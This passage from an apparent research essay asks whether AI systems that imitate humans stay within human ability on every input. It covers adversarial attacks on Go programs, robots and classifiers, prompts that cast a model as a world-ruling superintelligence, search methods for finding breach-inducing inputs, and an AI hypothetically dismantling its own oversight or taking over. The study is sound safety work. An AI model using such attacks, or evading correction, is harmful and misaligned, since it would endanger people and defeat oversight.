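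Dai's argument is an analogy, and the vision experiments support it only indirectly. But even if Dai is wrong about the size of the sensible region, an AI that stays within human behavior on every input can still be unsafe on some of them. If there is even one message on which the demonstrator would do something disastrous, a perfect imitator does the same, even though $b(x) = 0$ on every input. All of the resulting risk falls in $\Pr(E \mid \text{no } B)$, the chance of disaster without a breach, which a human-level ceiling doesn't limit.

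Asking people for more demonstrations on strange inputs may not help. A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes this point about adversarial training, which needs correct labels for the inputs it generates. If human values are already vulnerable to adversarial inputs, people will label some of the generated inputs incorrectly.

### A position of power no human has held

The demonstrator standard has the least evidence to draw on when the input puts the imitator in total control of humanity. Matthew Barnett raised his "zero data" objection about this case in the forum thread on Cohen and Hutter. He pointed out that even the gradual way people acquire power reflects their abilities rather than their wants.

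Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, replied that human motives would keep a good imitator away from such a position. He argued that somebody with \$10 million would rather put it in index funds than take large risks for \$10 trillion, and that an imitator would share that preference. He was also confident that the vast majority of people would not cause extinction even with total control, because people want power partly for the praise, and extinction would leave nobody to give it. Barnett agreed about the risk-taking and was "pretty confident" about extinction too, but called this an extrapolation beyond anyone's experience.

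Much of Grilo's reply concerns how rarely a faithful imitator would reach total control, so it is an argument for an average-case guarantee. A worst-case guarantee has to cover that position however it arises. A user can easily put a text predictor there by telling it, in one paragraph, that it now runs the world.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in the same thread that some people do want mass death, including some religious extremists and radical environmentalists. Under the any-human standard, an imitator that acted like them would still be within the ceiling. Grilo answered that such groups won't be the ones training the most powerful models, and that the leading models imitate most humans. He was in effect arguing that the demonstrator standard is the right one and that most demonstrators are decent.

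That answer works less well when the demonstrator is a crowd, as it is for a text predictor. What the crowd would write after input $x$ is a weighted mixture of what its members would write:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, p_i(a \mid x)$$

Here $w_i(x)$ is the probability that person $i$ is the author, given that somebody wrote $x$. Suppose one writer in a million wants mass death, and such writers are ten million times as likely as anyone else to produce a certain opening paragraph. After that paragraph, the odds are ten to one that the author is one of them, so a perfect imitator will probably continue as one of them would. The right input can single out almost any member of the crowd, so over all inputs, the demonstrator standard for a large crowd is not much stricter than the any-human standard.

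Cohen and Hutter have an answer to Barnett that doesn't depend on restraint. They consider an imitator that someone has deliberately prompted to continue a story about a superintelligence taking over the world. A human author could describe the takeover only in outline, because people can't write a plan that would work. A faithful imitator couldn't write one either, even if the character's actions were connected to the internet. This argument applies the capability standard to a very strange input. It is a good argument about gaining power, but it doesn't help if the imitator already has power, because causing extinction from a position of total control might take only ordinary ability.

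### Which standard can cover every input

A standard that counts a reply as human if any human would give it rules out very little in the worst case. It excludes bizarre replies, but somebody would commit most harmful acts within human ability in the right circumstances. The standard also has no definite meaning when no human can take in the input, as with an extremely long document.

The capability standard also rules nothing out if resources are unlimited, because people with enough paper and time could carry out by hand any calculation that a computer performs. Fixing the resources solves this. Ten professionals with thirty days and no software that reads for them could read only about a third of the hundred-million-word document, so reliably finding contradictions anywhere in it would be a breach. With a hundred professionals, it might not be. The choice of resources is somewhat arbitrary,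 and judging particular responses may still be very hard, but once the resources are fixed, there is a definite answer for each input about what those people could do.

The demonstrator standard is usable when a real demonstrator can receive the input. For online imitation, Cohen and colleagues compare running their imitator with having the demonstrator act the whole time. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability is also bounded with the imitator in charge, while requests for the demonstrator's help quickly become rarer. This gives "what the demonstrator would do" an exact meaning, but it protects only against events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. If the fraudster's email would probably have fooled the clerk, the theorem places no useful limit on the loss.

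A ceiling on ability is therefore well defined over every possible input, provided that it states the resources. Such a ceiling would support Barnett's argument that imitators are safe because they will lack the power to take over. Cohen and Hutter also rely on human restraint, so they need the demonstrator standard, which has a clear meaning only on inputs that a demonstrator could face.

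## The argument that the ceiling must hold on every input

A ceiling on ability has a definite meaning on every input once someone states the resources, so we can ask whether it must hold on every input. The argument that it must has four premises.

1. People rely on the ceiling to prevent harm that nobody can undo.
2. A single breach can be enough to cause such harm.
3. An imitator that is accurate on natural inputs still has some inputs on which it is likely to commit a breach.
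4. Once the imitator is in use, something will find or produce those inputs.

If all four premises are true, an average-case guarantee is not enough, and an imitator is safe only if it has no such inputs. The parts of the argument come from different writers, some of whom accept one premise but doubt another.

### Irreversible harm from a single breach

Cohen and Hutter use human limits to argue that imitators would not cause extinction, which is irreversible. In 2018, Christiano demanded a model that never fails catastrophically, however well it performs on average, because he also worried about irreversible harm.

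Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) had already asked for something similar in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They concentrate on guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes," which they consider indispensable wherever a small mistake can be catastrophic. They find conformal prediction insufficient for their purposes. This method gives a set of answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time.

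The same agenda gives a reason to doubt that anyone should rely on the ceiling. Taylor and colleagues call a safety method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on a system's "inability to come up with a particular strategy", and relying on a human-level ceiling means depending on that kind of inability. A cautious developer would add human reviewers, monitoring software and limits on what the imitator can access, so a plan beyond human ability would have to get past all of them. These protections help, but they are weakest when the ceiling has failed, because people design most of them to stop other people. A bank's fraud checks, for example, are meant to stop human fraudsters, and a plan beyond human ability might defeat both the checks and the reviewer.

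A more serious objection is that people can recover from a breach in many uses. Suppose an imitator answers a trillion requests a year and breaches the ceiling once per billion, or a thousand times a year. If it drafts refund emails, the shop can correct a bad reply, so perhaps only one breach in a million does irreversible harm. The chance of such harm in a year is then about 0.1%. But if the imitator administers the computers on which its own overseers depend, perhaps one breach in a hundred does irreversible harm, which would mean about ten such harms a year.

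Christiano accepts most of this objection, since he expects retraining to fix ordinary errors. He worries about a failure in which the system dismantles whatever was supposed to correct it. The argument therefore applies only to uses in which a breach could plausibly prevent recovery. These include the scenario that Cohen and Hutter set out to rule out, though many current uses of text predictors don't qualify.

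"Zero significant mistakes" also doesn't require an imitator to know what a human would do on every strange input. Taylor and colleagues cite a precedent called KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits its data, answers only when all of them agree, and otherwise asks a human. Under certain conditions, it makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions, even if the inputs stop resembling earlier ones. An imitator could meet a worst-case ceiling in a similar way, because asking for help never breaches the ceiling. However, efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee assumes that one of the hypotheses is correct.

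### Whether an accurate imitator still has bad inputs

A system can make no errors in millions of tests and still be systematically wrong. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million random samples. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres, but random samples almost never landed on them.

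Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, and Christiano disagreed about such flaws in 2018, in the comments on Zhu's FAQ. Yudkowsky expected "weird squiggles" in any function learned by gradient descent, the usual way of training a network. He meant inputs that look typical of the training data but on which the function departs from what its makers intended. He predicted that powerful intelligences would still be able to find them when people began building AI with general human-level ability. He wrote that "you cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power", at least in any amount the universe could supply. He also said he would recommend giving a billion dollars to Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on the problem, if Goodfellow could use it productively.

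Christiano guessed that the flaws came from a lack of capacity. The smallest network that classifies every slightly altered image correctly is bigger than the smallest one that gets most of them right, so it also needs more data. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Christiano also thought that avoiding catastrophe was a different problem from classifying every image correctly, because it doesn't require a network to match a complicated boundary. A great many possible models satisfy some "easy" property on all inputs, and training can search among them for one that performs well.

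This seems the right way to see the ceiling, at least on the capability standard. The ceiling alone is easy to satisfy, since a network with random parameters answers everything with gibberish and never exceeds human ability. Satisfying it is harder when the network must also imitate experts near the top of human ability, because there is little margin below the ceiling. The demonstrator standard is much harder to meet, because any squiggle is a failure.

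Most of the evidence since 2018 concerns image classifiers. Taylor and colleagues note that much of this work trains machines to imitate how people label data. In that sense, a classifier is an imitator with very few possible actions. A fooled classifier fails the demonstrator standard, but it can't exceed human ability, because a person can give any label that it can.

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack Davis leaned toward Christiano's view. Gaziv and colleagues had found that changes which fool robust networks also fool people, and Davis took this as a clue that better and perhaps more expensive training could remove the squiggles. Wei Dai disagreed in a comment on the essay. Dai thought adversarial training treated symptoms, such as attention to fine texture, rather than the cause. It also needs a model of which attacks are allowed, and Dai doubted anyone could write one for a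 superintelligent attacker.

Another commenter replied that the texture problem fades with scale. One very large vision network relied on shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Dai suspected researchers had corrected the bias deliberately, and worried that a fix that came ten years after the first transformative AI would be too late.

Measurements of adversarial training partly support both sides. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained classifiers of many sizes on tiny photographs. Their best network got 74% right when an attacker could change each color value by up to 8 parts in 255, three points above the previous record. Their fitted curves level off near 90%. People also score about 90% on such images, because some of the changes turn the picture into something else. This supports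 Christiano's view that capacity, data and adversarial training lead toward human performance. But reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. That much computation is physically possible but beyond any developer's reach, at least with these methods.

Adding more ordinary training data improves robustness only slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and finds that robustness grows roughly with the logarithm of dataset size. Careful data selection and larger models mattered more than the training paradigm.

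The most direct recent support for Yudkowsky comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. After collecting many such images, they estimated how many independent directions the images varied in:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

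Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. If the images vary equally in $m$ directions and not at all in the others, $d$ equals $m$. The measured $d$ was about 10 for real photographs of one kind of object, and about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for images that an ordinary network classified as cats. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the network classifies far more images as cats than people would, and most of them look like static.

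Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower dimensions, as Christiano might have hoped, but even the most robust had a dimension of about 250. Salvatore and colleagues think language models probably have the same problem, with exponentially many gibberish strings that make any given next word likely, but did not measure this.

So far, the squiggles have shrunk roughly as Christiano expected, but some remain, as Yudkowsky expected. Neither prediction has been refuted, because Christiano was predicting what would happen with enough capacity, and nobody has trained a network with that much.

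Experiments on robots provide evidence about pure imitators. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five kinds of behavior-cloned robot controller, the best of which normally succeed at their tasks nearly every time. For each controller, they computed one faint pattern and added it to every camera image. When they had access to the controller's parameters, the pattern cut average success by at least 65%. Patterns computed for one kind of controller also worked on others, and in the worst case reduced success at lifting a cube by 88%.

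These imitators were accurate on natural inputs and still failed on some others, but the robots failed through incompetence, such as by not lifting a cube. The argument depends on inputs that produce more skill than any human has, and the evidence on classifiers and robots doesn't show that such inputs exist. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) objects that there is "no reason to believe" that a pure imitator would generalize beyond the ability of the people it imitates.

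*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a reason to think an imitator could exceed the human ceiling. Developers train text predictors on nearly everything people have written, so a predictor might plan with more knowledge than any one person has. It could also work faster than people, use software tools and run as many copies, while human teams lose time talking and coordinating. These advantages make a breach plausible if the ceiling is what one person or a small team can do in a fixed amount of time. They are weaker support for a breach in a single output. A predictor that has learned both a chemist's knowledge and a lawyer's may only write like one or the other, because that is what its training text contains. Some input might make it combine the two in a way no human team could, but that is a conjecture.

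A developer could also try to build an imitator for which the premise is false. Cohen and colleagues designed an online imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for help. It therefore asks more often on unfamiliar inputs. But they later acknowledged that nobody knows a practical way to approximate this method, and that no leading language model works this way.

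### What would find the inputs

Bad inputs do no harm if they never arrive. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people assume the worst for several different reasons and often confuse them. He lists six:

- Something is optimizing against you.
- A process with no hostile aim is choosing from a space that mostly contains bad things.
- You want a solution general enough to work under any assumptions.
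- Your work would make the most difference in worlds that are worse than you expect.
- Many mishaps are each unlikely, but all of them have to be avoided.
- People are generally too optimistic about their plans.

Mary Phuong proposed separating when to believe that things will go badly from when to work on cases where they do. For example, a cryptographer can design a system on the assumption that someone reads every message without predicting that anyone will. The premise that something will find the bad inputs is a prediction, so reasons to work on cases where something does find them don't support it.

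The possibility of an attacker is the clearest reason to believe the prediction. Shlegeris rejects the reply that only a small part of the space of actions is disastrous, because a powerful process is selecting for that part. He says that anyone offering reassurance has to show that there is no adversarial selection, that the bad actions don't exist, or that they are too hard for the adversary to find. For an imitator's inputs, showing that bad ones don't exist amounts to a worst-case guarantee, and showing that they are too hard to find amounts to a budgeted one. A worst-case guarantee is therefore sufficient but not necessary, even against a determined attacker.

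A weaker guarantee can be enough when prompts are selected without hostile intent. Suppose a company draws a thousand prompts from the ordinary distribution $D$ and keeps the one that leads to the most sales. The chance that it keeps prompt $x$ is at most the chance that $x$ was among the thousand, which is at most $1{,}000 \times D(x)$. A bounded-shift guarantee with $k = 1{,}000$ therefore covers this search. It doesn't cover a program that builds prompts piece by piece, because the program can create prompts that $D$ would practically never produce.

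Training is also a selection process, and Shlegeris admits that he had been making a mistake about it. Because gradient descent isn't adversarial, the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those it could produce, not on whether any exist. A developer who could show that training yields a safe imitator 99% of the time would have a 99% chance of getting one. Showing that an imitator is safe on 99% of inputs would not give comparable protection against an attacker, who can choose inputs from the other 1%.

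Another reason, which isn't on Shlegeris's list, is that the true distribution of inputs is unknown. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It learned to detect brightness instead, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were from sunny days and all those of American tanks were from cloudy days. They then imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks once the system is in use. The inputs would then depend on the system's own behavior, so a guarantee that assumed they would resemble the training data would no longer apply.

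Christiano gave a numerical example of how use can uncover failures that testing missed. Suppose it takes $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure. A year of testing is about $2^{24.9}$ seconds, enough to find 24 failures. If a million copies in use for a year uncovered failures at the same rate, they would reach the 44th, 20 more than the developer found in testing.

A developer who knows nothing about which inputs an AI will receive needs a stronger guarantee than one who faces a realistic attacker. If the inputs could come from any distribution, they could come from one that produces only the worst input, so only a worst-case guarantee is enough. But no developer is completely ignorant, and one who can estimate how far the inputs might shift needs only a guarantee that covers shifts up to that size, provided the estimate is right.

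### If the inputs can be found only at some cost

Neither a searcher nor the world is likely to produce the prime-factor trigger, so it is a counterexample to the claim that something will find every bad input. A more defensible claim is that something might find one, with enough computation, knowledge or luck. This weaker premise shows only that finding a breach must be sufficiently unlikely, given everything that could supply inputs while the imitator is in use, and not that the ceiling must hold on every input.

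How unlikely depends on the harm. Let $F$ be the event that some source supplies an input that causes a breach, $h$ the chance that irreversible harm follows, and $\tau$ the largest risk of such harm that people will accept. The requirement is

$$\Pr(F) \le \frac{\tau}{h}$$

Suppose people will accept a one-in-a-million risk of irreversible harm. If finding a breach of the ceiling would lead to such harm one time in ten thousand, a 1% chance that something finds one is tolerable. If it would lead to harm half the time, the chance must be no more than two in a million. Complete certainty is required only if people accept no risk, and they don't apply that standard to anything else they build.

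This guarantee has a budget, which must cover every source of inputs over the whole period of use, as the headline trigger showed.

Experiments on language models used to classify text give some idea of how much computing power attackers need relative to defenders, though only by analogy, since the models weren't imitating people. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) finds that attackers had the advantage at every model size studied. When defenders doubled the computing power they spent on adversarial training, attackers could restore their success rate by less than doubling their own. The trend across sizes suggests that larger models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

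Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed public data on adversarially trained classifiers from the Pythia family of models. The computation needed to push attack success below 10% grew as the 0.6 power of model size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. The computation needed to train the model grew faster than that. If the same held for imitators, protection would take a shrinking share of a developer's computing budget as models grew. But a success rate near 10% is far too high for any use in which a breach could be irreversible, and the computation needed to lower it to one in a million could grow quite differently.

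## The argument that naturally occurring inputs are enough

The four-premise argument for a ceiling on every input assumes that some inputs would make an accurate imitator more capable than people, and that something will find them. If strange inputs only make an imitator worse, or if nobody could find the inputs that make it more capable without already having superhuman ability, the ceiling needs to hold only on inputs that arise in ordinary use. Three separate arguments support this narrower requirement.

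### Strange inputs should cause incompetence

Christiano distinguishes two ways an AI system can fail. In a "benign" failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs poorly. In a "malign" failure, it stays competent but applies its skill to a goal that nobody intended. *Incompetent* and *competent* failure are plainer names, because a benign failure can still do harm. For example, an imitator running a power station fails benignly if it reacts to a strange sensor reading by opening valves at random.

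An incompetent failure, such as answering with gibberish, can't take a model above human level. Christiano thinks competent failures are less likely, partly because he thinks a network gets its intelligence only from training. If part of a network does almost nothing on the training data, training can't have made that part intelligent. A competent failure must therefore use parts that were already active during training, under conditions that make them do something else.

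Christiano concluded from this only that developers might detect competent failures by studying how a model processes its training data. He also warned that the reasoning is subtle and easy to get wrong. The case for natural inputs extends that reasoning to a stronger conclusion. If skill comes only from training, and training rewards an imitator only for human skill, then no input should bring out more than human skill.

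One objection is that a strange input could redirect skills the imitator already has. In an example of Christiano's, aliens evolve humans in a simulation to obtain a mathematician, then take some of them out and give them alien mathematics problems. The humans might solve every problem faithfully because they expect to die otherwise, but stop as soon as they see a chance to escape. They would escape using the same intelligence they had used to solve the problems.

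Cohen and Hutter discuss Yudkowsky's related worry that an imitator that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must contain the ability to do so, and might use it against people. They reply that a planning subroutine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Imitating a person requires running the subroutine with human versions of these, and the resulting plan does nothing until something carries it out. This is a good reply for ordinary inputs, but a strange input might change the goal, and if the imitator's outputs control an email account, its plans may be carried out.

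An input that makes an imitator use a skill for a different purpose creates a safety problem, but it doesn't necessarily push the imitator above human level. An imitator that learned persuasion from salespeople and used it for fraud would be doing what human fraudsters do. To refute the argument, an input has to bring out more skill than people have, and something has to produce that extra skill.

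### Imitating people who plan

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger suggested that a flexible model that favors simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn an inexact version of the process behind them, including planning. For example, an imitator of people who plan only a few years ahead might learn to plan with no time limit. Such a planner would have reason to seek money and control, because these help with almost any long-term goal. Krueger later explained that he was worried about better-than-human planning, since it is presumably simpler to describe than human planning with its shortcuts and lapses.

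Cohen and Hutter reply that an advanced imitator should be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. On the view they are answering, the optimal way to achieve most goals is to take control of humanity first, and no human has ever behaved like that. Even very thorough human effort, such as manufacturing ever smaller computer chips, looks quite different from taking over the world to make sure of success.

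Data can quickly outweigh a learner's preference for simplicity, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose optimal planning takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than human planning, so the learner starts with odds of $2^{1000}$ to one in favor of optimal planning. If each recorded decision is half as likely under optimal planning as under human planning, 1,000 decisions cancel that advantage. Another hundred bring the odds to about $10^{30}$ to one against optimal planning.

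This works only for decisions on which the two hypotheses disagree. A planner with a ten-year horizon and one with no horizon might catch the same train to work. Cohen and Hutter consider the possibility that every recorded action in a few contexts happens to be optimal. An imitator might then learn to act optimally in those contexts and like a human everywhere else, but they think this would be a "curiously cumbersome" explanation of the whole dataset. A dataset containing only optimal actions would avoid that objection, but people generally can't recognize optimal actions, so it's unclear how anyone could assemble one.

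The reply seems strong against a planner that would seize power at the first opportunity, because its behavior would differ from a human's in many situations. It is weaker against a planner only slightly better than its demonstrators, since an imitator that looked one step further ahead than they do might agree with them on nearly every record. On most inputs, such an imitator would exceed human level slightly at most, but nobody has shown that this holds for every input.

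Krueger called the point about human behavior "a very good argument" but was not sure it was decisive. He pictures a neural network learning through a series of sudden insights, with something more like memorization in between. A network might learn to plan before it learns the human limits on planning, and it would be dangerous during that gap. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learner to make any small correction that improves its predictions, which would close the gap for inputs like those in the records. Training doesn't reward corrections that matter only on other inputs.

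Krueger also notes that people may base decisions on information that the imitator lacks. This caveat to his argument suggests another way an imitator could exceed human ability, without planning. Suppose a textbook prints a large number followed by its two prime factors. The author only had to choose two primes and multiply them. But the product comes first in the text, so a predictor scores better if it can factor, and training rewards a skill the author didn't need. No network is likely to learn to factor numbers with hundreds of digits this way, but many texts give a result before the work that produced it, so it isn't quite true that training rewards only human skill.

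### Asking for a superhuman character

Someone could try to get superhuman behavior from an imitator by giving it the opening of a story about a superintelligence. Cohen and Hutter answered that a faithful imitator can't write a working takeover plan, because no human author can.

They attribute the scenario to a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen, who considers it plausible enough to discuss but not likely. In their reconstruction, an imitator comes to believe that its own recent actions are part of the origin story of a superintelligence, and then acts out the ending. They doubt this would happen by default, because the hypothesis that humans on Earth produced the data explains the data better and is also true. But a user could easily set up the scenario on purpose, so their answer has to depend on what the author would write.

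Training strengthens that answer. When a story in the records reaches the point where the machine reveals its plan, the next paragraph is a person's invention and is usually vague about the difficult parts. An imitator scores best by being vague about the same parts. Presenting the request as nonfiction, such as an article from a physics journal of 2090, doesn't obviously help, because any such article in the records is also a person's invention.

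The answer is less convincing if an imitator can combine what many authors know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small scale in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). They generated a web of facts about fictional people, places and other things, divided it into 5,000 clusters, and simulated experts who each knew one cluster. They then trained a billion-parameter language model on six million paragraphs of the experts' writing.

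Each test question required two facts from different clusters, so no single expert could answer it. For instance, a question might ask for the occupation of a town's founder when one expert knew who founded the town and another knew the founder's occupation. The training text included up to 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge, to teach the model the format. With all 80,000, the model answered 34% of the cross-expert questions correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that used simple statistical shortcuts. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, and it rose to over 60% when the model could write down the intermediate fact before answering.

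The model therefore answered questions that none of its demonstrators could, on inputs that its training data did not contain. This is evidence against the claim that unfamiliar inputs bring only incompetence. How much it threatens the ceiling depends on whom the comparison includes. Abreu and colleagues count a model $h$ as having *transcended* its experts $f_1, \dots, f_k$ if its average score $R$ on the test questions is higher than the best expert's:

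$$R(h) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The comparison is with individuals. Two experts who could talk to each other would have answered every cross-expert question that fell between their two clusters, so the model beat each expert but did much worse than the right pair. Under a capability standard that allows a team of experts and time to talk, none of its answers was a breach. When the model wrote down the middle step, it was putting together two things that experts had already written. (An imitator can also outdo its demonstrators without an unusual input, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed with a chess imitator and a change in how they sampled its moves.)

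The results of Abreu and colleagues suggest that an imitator could combine knowledge that no single author has, so "what a human author could write" should mean what a large, well-organized group of authors could write. A plan to take over the world would presumably need steps that nobody knows, or more knowledge than any team could combine. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover *skill discovery*, so their results are not evidence that an imitator could supply the unknown steps.

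Discovery is hard to test in modern models, because their training data contains most of what people have discovered. Models trained only on old text could help. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models, with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930. A researcher could give one of them experimental results from later decades and search for a prompt that leads it to produce a theory nobody had before the cutoff.

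The comparison measures only how well each model predicts text from before and after its cutoff. A model with a 1913 cutoff needed about 1.24 bits per byte to encode earlier text and 1.60 to encode later text, so it predicted later text less well, as expected. New vocabulary and subjects could account for the difference, and we can infer little from it about whether the model could discover anything.

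### Whether finding the input takes superhuman ability

A defender of natural inputs could also argue that anyone able to find an input that produces superhuman action would already be dangerous and would hardly need the imitator. Suppose an input makes an imitator write a working plan for seizing control of a country. If the finder wrote the input by working out what the plan had to include, they did much of the planning themselves. If they tried millions of inputs and kept the one that worked, they had to recognize a working plan among millions of bad ones, which may also require superhuman judgment.

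The argument's weak point is its assumption that searching requires understanding. A program can search by changing an input slightly and keeping the change if the score rises, which requires no understanding of why the change helped. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that an adversary might be "a relatively stupid optimization process", such as gradient descent.

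How long the search takes depends largely on feedback. Suppose an input works only if each of 100 yes-or-no features is set correctly. A searcher who learns nothing until all 100 are right may have to try all $2^{100}$ combinations, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second. If the score improves a little with each correct feature, the searcher can settle them one at a time, in about a hundred attempts.

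The argument is therefore weak for tasks in which a computer can easily score partial progress. Breaking into a computer system might be such a task, because a program can check how far each attempt got. The argument is much stronger for seizing a country, because scoring a plan to do that means either carrying it out, which attracts attention when it fails, or predicting its effects, which is hard. Even there, the argument covers only the first person to find the input, since anyone can copy it afterward. It also doesn't apply to inputs that turn up without a search, like the headline from 2030.

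### What happened when programs attacked Go players

Some of the best evidence on how much ability a searcher needs comes from the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat KataGo by having it play repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo. The attacker could also run KataGo's network to predict its replies.

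The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo ran ten million steps of lookahead per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

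Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. A simpler attacker took 0.13% and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without lookahead, by tricking it into passing too early. A Go expert on the team learned the ring strategy by studying the attacker's games, then won over 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attacker then lost all 50 games in one test. After the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games against a defended version of KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defenses by training new attackers against each.

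| Defense | New attacker's win rate | Lookahead steps per move by the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense | 81% | 512 |
| A different network design (a vision transformer) | 78% | 65,536 |

The attacker that won 91% of its games had found a new trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones. The others used variations on the ring that look much alike to a human. Lookahead helped in some cases. The attacker with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when the defended program used 4,096 steps of lookahead, but a different attacker beat the same program in 42% of games even at 65,536 steps. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes few resources, but that the defended programs still lose to newly trained attackers.

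These results count against the idea that a finder needs ability comparable to its target's. A program that loses to amateurs found reliable ways to beat a superhuman player, using a fraction of the computation. However, it had a clear score, since every game ends in a win or a loss, and it could practice against its target as much as it needed.

The results also fit Christiano's account, because KataGo's skill didn't extend to a kind of position that was rare in its training. But they don't show that strange inputs can only make a system worse. Wang and colleagues rewarded the attacker for winning, so it looked for positions in which KataGo plays badly. Nobody searched for positions in which it plays better than usual, so the lack of examples isn't evidence that there are none.

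KataGo doesn't imitate humans either. It learned by playing against itself, although part of its network learns to copy the moves that its own lookahead selects. The robot controllers that researchers have attacked are closer to an AI trained to imitate humans, since they learned only from demonstrations. But as in Go, the attackers were trying to make the system fail.

Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, found that a pattern computed to disrupt cube lifting accidentally raised a simple controller's success by 40% on a harder task, fitting a nut onto a rod. They suggest that this could be chance, since they ran few trials, or that a little noise sometimes helps a stuck robot. Becoming unstuck is well within human ability, so the result doesn't show the robot exceeding human level. It does show that a disturbance doesn't always make an imitator less successful.

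Patil and colleagues also describe targeted attacks, which push a robot toward movements the attacker has chosen. An attacker who specifies every movement supplies the plan, and the robot only executes it. These attacks fit the finder's-ability argument better than the Go results do.

A more direct test would be to search for inputs that make an imitator more capable. For example, researchers could train a chess imitator on games between weak players, then search for opening positions or game descriptions that make it play better than any of those players. If a long search found nothing, that would be evidence that, at least in chess, imitators fail incompetently on strange inputs.

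### Natural inputs are the inputs of deployment

This argument works only if "natural" refers to the inputs an imitator receives in use, not the ones it was trained on. Ordinary use produces many inputs that were not in the training data. The two are easy to confuse because Christiano's reasoning is about training data and "unnatural" can sound like "unfamiliar".

If a company adopts the imitator for a new task, inputs that were one in a billion during training might become one in a thousand in use. Any breaches they cause would then be a million times as common, even though no one is searching for such inputs. A developer who relied on the training average would miss the change.

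Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for online imitation has the right form because it limits the probability of events while the imitator is running. If training stops at deployment, the developer has to estimate which inputs the imitator will receive over the whole period of use, and the average-case guarantee has to hold for those inputs.

That guarantee would be enough for an imitator that sorts a company's old invoices, provided that nobody wrote them with the imitator in mind. It isn't enough when the people or programs supplying the inputs have a reason to choose them for their effect on the imitator.

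## Inputs chosen by users and by other AI agents

Most users send an imitator natural inputs, but a few people and programs search for adversarial ones. Developers usually can't tell in advance which users will do this, so they have to plan for both kinds of input.

### Millions of ordinary users

An average-case guarantee suits ordinary users, as long as the developer tightens it in proportion to the number of requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and so produces about one harmful output a day. To keep the chance of even one breach in $n$ requests below $\delta$, the average probability of a breach must be no more than about $\delta/n$. For a trillion requests a year and a 1% chance of any breach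 in that year, the limit is $10^{-14}$ per request.

Angell and colleagues also measured how much repetition and wording affect whether a model gives harmful answers. They sent 313 harmful requests to each of five small models. These models had learned to refuse such requests, so the results apply to pure imitators only by analogy. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request from the same model, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

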